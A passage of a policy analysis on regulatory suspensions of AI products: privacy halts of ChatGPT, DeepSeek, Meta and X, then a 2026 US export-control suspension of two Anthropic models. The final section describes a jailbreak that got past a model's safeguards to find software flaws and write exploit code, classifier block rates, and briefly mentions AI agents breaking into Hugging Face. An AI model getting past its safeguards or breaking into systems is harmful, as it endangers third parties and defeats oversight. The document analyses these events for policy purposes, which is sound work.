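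Evasion makes the losses from a suspension harder to measure, because some of the people counted as having lost access to ChatGPT were still using it. *Beyond Code* used only the first week of data for this reason, and Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates in the larger study as a lower bound. Evasion also weakens the suspension itself, since a child in Milan with a VPN was no safer than before and the Garante could not see what that child did.

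All these studies measure the losses the halt caused and how easily people evaded it, but not the value of what the Garante learned, so they can't show whether the halt was worthwhile. If programmers' losses were as small as the 2024 paper suggests, even modest benefits could have justified them. But programmers are only one group of users, and the only benefits that count are those the Garante could not have obtained just by asking questions.

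### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app became available in South Korea in January 2025, and the country's Personal Information Protection Commission began inspecting it the same month. New downloads stopped in February. The Express Tribune reports that the commission halted them after DeepSeek acknowledged overlooking some Korean requirements, but CADE's *Privacy violations* says the company stopped them voluntarily. DeepSeek probably agreed with the commission to stop them during the investigation. The suspension was milder than Italy's because people who had already installed the app could keep using it.

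The commission seems to have made its most important discovery before the halt. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* says that DeepSeek withdrew the app after investigators detected it silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Investigators can find such traffic by running an app on a test phone and recording which servers it connects to. They can do this without the company's cooperation or knowledge, but the app has to be working.

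On 24 April the commission announced it had found that DeepSeek had sent information about users' devices, networks and apps to several companies in China and the US without proper consent (MLex, *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers*, 2025). DeepSeek had also sent the questions users typed into the chatbot to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company linked to ByteDance. DeepSeek told the commission that this was meant to improve the service.

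Some other problems resembled those in Italy. DeepSeek used people's questions to develop its AI without letting them opt out. It said it did not collect data from children under 14, but had no way of checking users' ages. Its privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, and left out information that Korean law requires about deleting data and keeping it secure, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

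DeepSeek fixed several of these faults during the halt. *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports that the company introduced an opt-out on 17 March, after the commission had complained. DeepSeek says it stopped sending users' questions to Volcano on 10 April, and it added age checks before the inspection ended.

The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the questions it had already sent to Volcano, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the same legal force as an official order, and DeepSeek would have to report how it had carried them out. The deletion will be hard to check because the data went to a company in Beijing.

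DeepSeek downloads resumed in South Korea on 28 April, four days after the announcement. The company had published a privacy policy in Korean but accepted only some of the recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission planned to monitor DeepSeek after its return. In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI had to meet seven conditions before ChatGPT could return.

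### Tests, documents and leverage

The two authorities learned about the products in different ways, and the halt helped with only some of them.

| | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's own tests | Showed that ChatGPT made false statements about people | Showed that the app contacted ByteDance servers |
| Published policies | Said nothing about the use of non-users' data for training | Left out the transfers abroad and how to delete data |
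| The company's answers | Described the training data and the leak, mostly after the halt | Gave a reason for the transfers to Volcano |
| Changes during the halt | Opt-outs, age questions and a new legal basis for training | Opt-out, age checks and an end to the transfers of users' questions |

The halts mainly gave the authorities leverage to get the products changed. OpenAI had used the same privacy policy for all its users and had seen no need for an age check, but a month's suspension in Italy led it to change its position on both. The Garante also avoided a long argument over whether the law required age checks, which OpenAI still disputed in 2024. Both authorities could have run their tests, read the published policies and demanded answers without a halt, and the Garante received its most detailed answers while ChatGPT was available.

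A suspension gives an authority leverage only if the company wants to return to the market. On 28 January 2025, the Garante announced that it had asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and on 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop using Italians' data. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked for a meeting within days of a similar order, and DeepSeek itself later gave the Korean commission explanations and corrected problems with its service. An order against a company that denies being subject to the law may still protect people, but the authority is unlikely to learn anything from it.

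Neither suspension led directly to a general rule. The Italian conditions applied only to OpenAI, and the Korean recommendations only to DeepSeek. Other developers could read them and adjust their own products. The European task force considered the same problems for a wider audience, but its views were not binding.

### Dangers outside privacy law

Privacy authorities could act quickly because they already had a law that covered chatbots and the power to stop a company from breaking it. Those powers cover only the handling of personal data. The paid version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, the model that the Future of Life Institute had used as the threshold for its proposed pause, but none of the Garante's nine conditions concerned whether the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. The Garante's closest concern was that children might receive unsuitable answers.

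A developer could therefore satisfy a privacy authority completely and still release a dangerous model, or break privacy law with an otherwise harmless one. If a company used a dangerous model only internally, with no Italian or Korean users, these authorities might have no reason to examine it.

An authority responsible for dangerous capabilities could copy the Italian procedure by setting a short list of conditions and letting the product return as soon as the company meets them, though the conditions would be harder to write. The Garante could check from its own office whether OpenAI had added a form or an age question, but checking that a model no longer helps with cyberattacks requires specialists with access to the model.

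## Meta and X in Ireland: from a halt to a European opinion

Two halts in Ireland in the summer of 2024 led to an interpretation of privacy law for the whole EU, which the Italian and Korean halts had not. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead privacy authority for many large technology companies, including Meta and X, because their EU bases are in Ireland. Both companies wanted to train AI on people's posts on their platforms.

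The two halts kept certain posts by people in Europe out of training but did not stop frontier AI development. The companies could still build models with other data, and Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, almost ten months into its halt.

### Two halts in one summer

Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The plan covered the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and was due to take effect on 26 June. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. SpaceDaily reports noyb's claim that Meta would also use non-public data going back to 2007.

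The DPC raised several problems with Meta during their early correspondence, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, had also asked for a pause, as its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) confirms. Meta called the halt a "step backwards for European innovation", according to Silicon Republic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Pauses European GenAI Development Over Privacy Concerns* (2024) reported that the pause prevented Meta from launching its AI assistant in Europe, so the company had a commercial reason to settle the DPC's concerns.

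X had already started processing European users' public posts on 7 May 2024 to train the Grok chatbot. An Irish law of 2018 lets the DPC ask the High Court to suspend the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC went to court on 8 August, the first time it had used this power as a lead authority (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X warned that it might be unable to serve European users if the DPC won, according to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*.

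The judge agreed that the case was urgent. X seemed to have accepted that it needed extra safeguards, but it had introduced them months after it began using the posts, and not for all users at once. X promised the court that it would stop training on posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made the promise permanent on 4 September, which ended the case.

Because X settled, the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The DPC had not decided that question for Meta either, and Europe's national authorities had no common position on it.

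### Fifteen weeks to an opinion

On the day X's case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion under Article 64(2) of the GDPR. This article lets any national authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission submit a question of general importance or one that affects several countries. The Board has eight weeks to answer once the file is complete, and its chair can add six more for a complex subject. National authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion when they investigate companies.

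The DPC asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, how a company can rely on legitimate interest to train or use a model, and what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The EDPB answered on 17 December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), just under fifteen weeks after the request. The European task force on ChatGPT had taken 13 months to produce preliminary views. The deadline probably explains much of the difference, but the Board also had an easier job, since it could answer general questions without waiting for national investigations to finish.

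The Board collected outside views at an online meeting on 5 November. The EDPB's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the stakeholder event* (2024) limited attendance to 150 people, one per organisation. It invited trade associations, companies, campaign groups, law firms and academics, and encouraged them to send someone with technical knowledge. Places went mostly to whoever applied first, although the Board could favour applicants with relevant expertise or different views. According to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on ‘AI models’* (2024), applications opened and closed on the same day, 15 October, which probably helped organisations that follow the Board closely.

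According to *EDPB Consultation on AI Models* (2024), the meeting ran from 9:30 to 16:00 and had two main topics: how to tell whether a model still processes personal data, and what safeguards could balance a company's interests against people's rights. The DPC's question about unlawful training did not get its own session.

The Board also drew on published research showing that people can recover personal data from some models. None of this evidence depended on a halt. Because the Board's task was to interpret the law, it would have had little use for anything the DPC found inside Meta's or X's models.

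### When a model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer would have far fewer obligations to the people in its training data if its model counted as anonymous. A language model stores patterns from those people's posts as numbers, not as a list of records, but someone can sometimes recover a post from those numbers.

The Board concluded that trained models are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is no more than an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. An authority has to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can obtain may have to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can access. A model built to imitate a particular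 person's voice cannot qualify as anonymous.

The developer has to prove that it complies. The Board advised authorities to ask where the training data came from, how the developer filtered it, and who tested the model and how. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This gives authorities some leverage without a halt and gives companies a reason to keep records.

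### The three-step test

OpenAI had switched to legitimate interest as its legal ground for training after the Italian order. The Board accepted that a developer can rely on this ground if it passes a test with three steps:

1. The developer must have an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real, such as building a chatbot or detecting fraud.
2. It must need the personal data. If it could achieve the same purpose just as well in a less intrusive way, it fails.
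3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest.

The balancing step is the hardest to predict, because it depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who wrote a public post on Facebook in 2009 knew that strangers might read it, but could hardly have foreseen that a language model would learn from it. The Board gave authorities a list of facts to consider, including a website's privacy settings and whether people know their data is online, but did not decide how such a case should come out. A developer can improve its chances with safeguards that go beyond its existing legal duties.

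The Board did not analyse the rules on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. But it cited a ruling by the EU's highest court that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Any large collection of social media posts almost certainly contains sensitive data, so a developer could pass all three steps and still break the law.

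### Models trained unlawfully

The Board's answer to the DPC's last question depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it.

| Situation after unlawful training | The Board's view |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and its developer uses it | The authority decides in each case whether the later use is unlawful too |
| The model contains personal data, and another company uses it | That company should have checked how the developer got the data, more thoroughly if the risks are high |
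| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The unlawful training should not affect the later use |

The last row is favorable to developers. A company that broke the law to build a model could keep the benefit if it could show that the finished model was anonymous, though it could still face a penalty for the training.

An authority can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is impossible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or even the model, as long as this is proportionate. Frontier models are very expensive to build, so authorities may well hesitate to order one deleted. Meta's halt therefore had option value, because while the posts stayed out of the model, the DPC could still say no without requiring Meta to destroy anything.

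### Meta's revised plan

After the opinion, Meta reassessed its plan and sent the Data Protection Commission (DPC) new documents. The DPC consulted other European authorities and recommended further changes. Many of the changes it listed in May 2025 resemble safeguards the Board had suggested.

| Safeguard in the opinion | Meta's change |
|---|---|
| Leave time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can use their rights | Gave users longer notice, and access to an objection form for more than a year |
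| Let people opt out before training starts | Made the form easier to use and available in the apps across Europe |
| Tell people about the training in several ways | Notified all users in 2024 and again in 2025 |
| Mask personal data in the training set | Removed identifying details and filtered the data |
| Stop the model from repeating personal data | Added output filters |

Meta had already sent some notices in 2024, so the opinion did not prompt every safeguard. The pause itself provided one of them, because users could keep filing objections while Meta waited.

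Meta planned to start training on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than it first intended. That month a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training, but the court refused.

The DPC learned about the plan and found its main faults before the halt, from what Meta had told it. It could also have asked for the European opinion while Meta was training. But because of the halt, Meta had to update its risk assessments before it could use the posts, whereas Italy's Garante received OpenAI's most important documents after ChatGPT had returned. The DPC also told Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working, which nobody could measure until training had begun.

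The halt lasted longer than was needed to answer the legal question. The DPC took almost twelve weeks to ask for the opinion, and Meta restarted more than five months after receiving it. As with the pause on gain-of-function research, deciding what to do with the answer took up much of the time.

### Case by case, or one rule for AI

Critics usually complain that the opinion left most questions to case-by-case judgement. A developer can learn from it what an authority will ask, but not whether its model will pass. The law firm Noerr wanted legislation to provide more certainty. In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, it welcomed a proposal to write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal basis for AI training, and described relying on consent as barely workable in practice.

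The Board's defence is that models differ, the technology changes quickly, and the law makes national authorities responsible for investigating particular models. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) adds that "AI" covers too many activities for a single answer. These arguments are persuasive for the balancing step, since a fraud detector and a chatbot trained on teenagers' posts affect people very differently. They are weaker for anonymity, where the Board could have said more about how small an "insignificant" chance has to be.

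The Board returned to anonymisation and data collection in July 2026, nearly nineteen months after the opinion. Guidance on them had been in its work programme since October 2024, before it issued the opinion. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are a draft for public consultation on how developers may copy personal data from websites. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, found them helpful but said they "do not answer every question".

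Meanwhile, the European Commission had proposed a more general answer in its digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to Agence Europe (2026), the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported the idea in February 2026, provided the law included safeguards.

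Member states repeatedly changed their position in the Council, where their governments negotiate. A compromise text in April rejected the article, and Agence Europe reported in a headline that the Council had "definitively" ruled it out. In May the Council moved the idea to a recital, an explanatory passage outside the binding articles. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and restored the provision on 3 September as Article 88 bis.

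The Council adopted its position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although the German objections reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) concerned cookie rules in the same package. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), the Council also wants an exception for some sensitive data in AI development, with added safeguards. This would fill part of the gap the Board had left.

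Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, called the plan "digital expropriation" in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). Campaigners argued that it would let AI companies use people's data almost without limit. But the plan would still require processing to comply with the GDPR's article on legitimate interest, which contains the three-step test. European Law Blog warns, more narrowly and convincingly, that the law would settle the first step in advance for everyone who works on AI, and that this could make authorities more lenient in the other two.

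The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. The DPC's halt led to an EU-wide opinion within about six months, but a binding rule on the same question will take at least two and a half years. If the Council's position is adopted, that rule will make it easier to justify the kind of training that Meta paused.

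## The US suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government wanted to stop two of Anthropic's models because of what they could do. It had no law written for that purpose, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Privacy authorities in Italy, South Korea and Ireland, by contrast, relied on laws that already covered what they wanted to stop. The US halt is still closer to what supporters of a pause for information have in mind, because it concerned a dangerous capability and officials examined the model before it returned.

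### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are versions of the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic gave it strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

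| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using them without a licence, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
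| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The administration decided to act in about a day. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the administration on Thursday 11 June about ways to bypass the model's safeguards. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, reports that Amodei had a series of tense calls with officials on Friday. According to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials first sought a voluntary withdrawal and turned to export controls within hours when that failed.

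Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Talks the following Monday ended with the controls still in place, as The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported.

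Lutnick relaxed the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, kept Fable 5 under restriction, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Fable 5 had been unavailable for more than eighteen days, after only three days on sale.

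### How an export rule became a pause

Companies normally consult published rules to find out whether they need an export licence, which is government permission to send something abroad. The Commerce Department can also send a private "is-informed letter" telling a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

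US export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore applied to a Canadian living in Boston as well as a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick also treated use of the models over the internet as an export, although the models stayed on the company's servers.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could only be sure of obeying the order by disabling both models for everyone, which it did that evening. Its other models remained available. As CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the government had not ordered a general shutdown. A developer that already checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans.

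The size of this pause therefore depended more on how Anthropic signed up its customers than on how dangerous the models were. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to know users' nationality. If developers start checking, a similar letter will stop much less use next time, and American criminals would still have access to the models.

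The suspension was an ordered deployment pause that also cut off some of Anthropic's own staff from the models. Anthropic could still train new models. The pause had no end date, and Lutnick's first letter did not explain what Anthropic would have to change. Unlike OpenAI in Italy, Anthropic had no published list of conditions and had to find out what the US government wanted through negotiation.

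### Two accounts of the reason

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government has given more than one reason for its response. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why these two models created this risk. Unnamed officials talked more about Anthropic's behavior. One of them blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*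 (2026). Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that Amazon was not the only company to raise concerns, and that the "crux of the issue" was how lightly Anthropic was taking the risk.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a House committee a more formal account in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing body.

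Anthropic's account is quite different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), released on the evening of the order, the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and it called the affair a misunderstanding. According to CEPA, a think tank, Anthropic also says that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

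Neither side has published documents that would show whether officials offered Anthropic a voluntary way to avoid the suspension. The two accounts conflict less over the jailbreak itself, since an official could accept that the technique was minor and still be alarmed that the company seemed to dismiss it. But the export rules concern the risk that Chinese military intelligence will use a model, which is different from carelessness in answering a warning. If the company's attitude was the main reason for the suspension, those rules are a poor legal basis for it.

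According to Kessler's account, only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter. If CAISI evaluated the jailbreak in that time, it must have worked very fast or relied on tests it had done before the release.

### What the halt revealed

Most of the evidence in this case either existed before the halt or could have come to light without it.

| Finding | Who vouches for it | Did it need a halt? |
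|---|---|---|
| Someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards to find software flaws | Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic after review | No, their report prompted the halt |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic | No, it was already making this comparison on 12 June |
| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases | Anthropic | Probably not, since a company can add one to a model in use |
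| CAISI considers both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic, describing CAISI's view | No, US officials could test the safeguards before release |
| Foreign military intelligence might obtain the models | The Commerce Department | It was a reason for the halt, not a result |

Officials also had unusually good access to the model and its safeguards before the halt. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour.

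Despite the official testing, Amazon's researchers found something that worried officials. The official testers might also have found it with more time, but adding testers with different habits may have been more useful than giving the same ones another month.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, Amazon had not shown that the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new.

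Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has some outside support. More than 100 experts signed an open letter on 14 June arguing that models of this class aren't uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work and considers it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. According to the same article, almost everything in the public record is secondhand, often from people with a stake in the outcome.

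Even if Anthropic's results are accurate, the comparison shows only that weaker models could do the particular tasks in the report. It doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same technique on much harder software. Anthropic's response is that the technique opened up only one kind of routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. An outside evaluator would most need to check this claim, by trying the jailbreak on problems that weaker models can't solve.

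Testers could also run such a check without a halt, as long as they had access to the model, the details of the jailbreak and a set of hard problems. But they would want to do it quickly, because an attacker who discovers a serious vulnerability keeps that knowledge after the company switches off the model.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the government's case, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian technology with military uses they exist to govern. The best argument for stopping first is that the harm from a stolen power grid password may be much harder to repair than the loss of a few days' access to Fable 5. If officials really feared that the jailbreak opened up the full abilities of Mythos 5 to anyone, a short halt while they checked was reasonable.

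That argument weakens the longer the halt lasts. Anthropic had offered its comparison with other models on the first evening, and government testers could have repeated it within days on models already on sale. The need to check the comparison does not easily explain all eighteen days. Some of the time went into building and testing a new safeguard, and some into negotiating what Anthropic would promise.

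### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

A classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks the main model from answering when a request looks harmful. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique stayed within this safety margin. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

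The figure covers the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence about variations on that technique or other jailbreaks. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Other defences matter at least as much as the percentage. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps customer data for 30 days to help it catch misuse.

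When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic itself says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Either the old jailbreak wasn't dangerous, or the fix sends a dangerous request to another model that may be able to carry it out. Anthropic clearly believes the jailbreak wasn't dangerous. The classifier probably did more to settle the dispute with the government than to make cyberattacks harder.

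William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, predicted something like this outcome in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He expected that the company would probably add defences and tests until the government was satisfied, but warned that there is never a permanent, foolproof fix. Anthropic also said when it released Fable 5 that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. So officials had to end the halt by judging the remaining risk acceptable, without proof that nobody would get past the safeguards again.

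CAISI's opinion would be the most useful evidence about how the Commerce Department decided to stop the models, but the public knows it only through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, the department stopped the models when its own testers could have advised against it. If CAISI reached this view during the halt, the department acted before its testers had finished. CAISI may also have thought the old safeguards were strong but not strong enough for a model with these abilities, and only a published assessment could settle the question.

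CAISI was poorly placed to provide one. In November, N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carried an Associated Press report, described a body with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. With so few resources, CAISI could easily have gained more from extra staff than from extra time.

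### When is a jailbreak serious?

The dispute showed that nobody had settled how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes the user well beyond what existing tools can do |
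| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find it, for example because it is already online |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Outsiders can't judge the others well without the details. A scale like this would have helped on 12 June, when officials and the company were arguing about how serious a finding was without any shared measure. But the companies that build the models are writing the scale, and a government could reasonably want its own threshold. Even if everyone agreed that a jailbreak scored 6 out of 10, someone would still have to decide whether 6 is enough to shut down a product.

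The scale may be the most useful result of the suspension, but it came more from the dispute than from the pause. The companies might have written the same document, perhaps with less urgency, after a public disagreement over a model that stayed on sale.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. In the letter of 30 June he added that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports. Anthropic described four undertakings in more detail:

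1. It will give selected government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and provide its own technical staff to help with testing.
2. It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its new safeguards for testing, and let officials see its reports on threats before it publishes them.
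3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests.
4. It will work towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

These promises could tell officials much about later models. The promise to report jailbreaks resembles an incident reporting rule, which the Commerce Department could not by itself have imposed on every developer. But Anthropic set no minimum period for early access and no deadline for reporting a jailbreak, and it acknowledged that it was already doing some of what it promised. It had collaborated with the government on testing for nearly two years.

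As in Italy and South Korea, the halt mainly gave the government leverage. Anthropic had considered the Amazon technique borderline, and without the halt it might not have accepted a classifier that blocks harmless requests more often. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic was also in court with the government over a separate dispute. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

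### The executive order on testing

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, Trump signed an executive order that set out a quite different process. It required federal agencies to create a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release and agree on "trusted partners" to use it early. The administration had dropped an earlier plan for 90 days of access because companies might find it too burdensome, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*.

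The order also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) noted that this work was almost certainly unfinished on 12 June. The government suspended Fable 5 about seven weeks before the deadline for setting that threshold.

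R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and accuses the administration of contradicting itself, because the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of frontier models. Lutnick's words support the accusation, since he wrote when lifting the controls that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The letter may still have been legal, because an executive order doesn't cancel powers that Congress gave the department under export law. But ten days earlier, developers had good reason to think they would not need approval.

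The voluntary process might not have prevented the dispute, because Anthropic had already let government testers examine Fable 5 before release. Officials had neither an agreed threshold for acting on a test result nor a procedure for telling the company what was wrong. More access during a 30-day waiting period would not have provided either.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a "small group of trusted partners". OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and was limiting the release at the government's request. It had also told officials about the partners' participation. In the announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards broader release in the coming weeks. Axios reported that the company also said the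 government reviews it had gone through were not sustainable.

This negotiated pause was less disruptive than the one two weeks before. Customers didn't lose a product they had already built into their work, and OpenAI could start learning from a small group of real users whose identities officials knew. The arrangement resembles the limited trials that Gans recommends, although trusted organisations are unlikely to try the misuse that officials worry about.

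OpenAI agreed to the request while its main competitor's best model was still off the market, so it is hard to know how voluntary the arrangement was. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

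This threat may be the most important rule to come out of the halt, although it is an unwritten one. The framework remained formally voluntary, but a developer that ignored it could expect a letter. The threat gives the government more access to information about future models, but it also means a company can't know in advance what it must show or how long a review might take.

### What the government did next

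On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished its framework, close to the 60-day deadline. Trump had ordered the framework before the suspension, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, so little credit for it can go to the Fable 5 episode. The framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders couldn't see whether officials had changed anything because of what they learned in June.

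The federal guidance that followed in October concerns AI agents that act without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance treats a harmful action as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it. Its central definition would therefore not cover a case where a user jailbreaks Fable 5 and asks it for exploit code.

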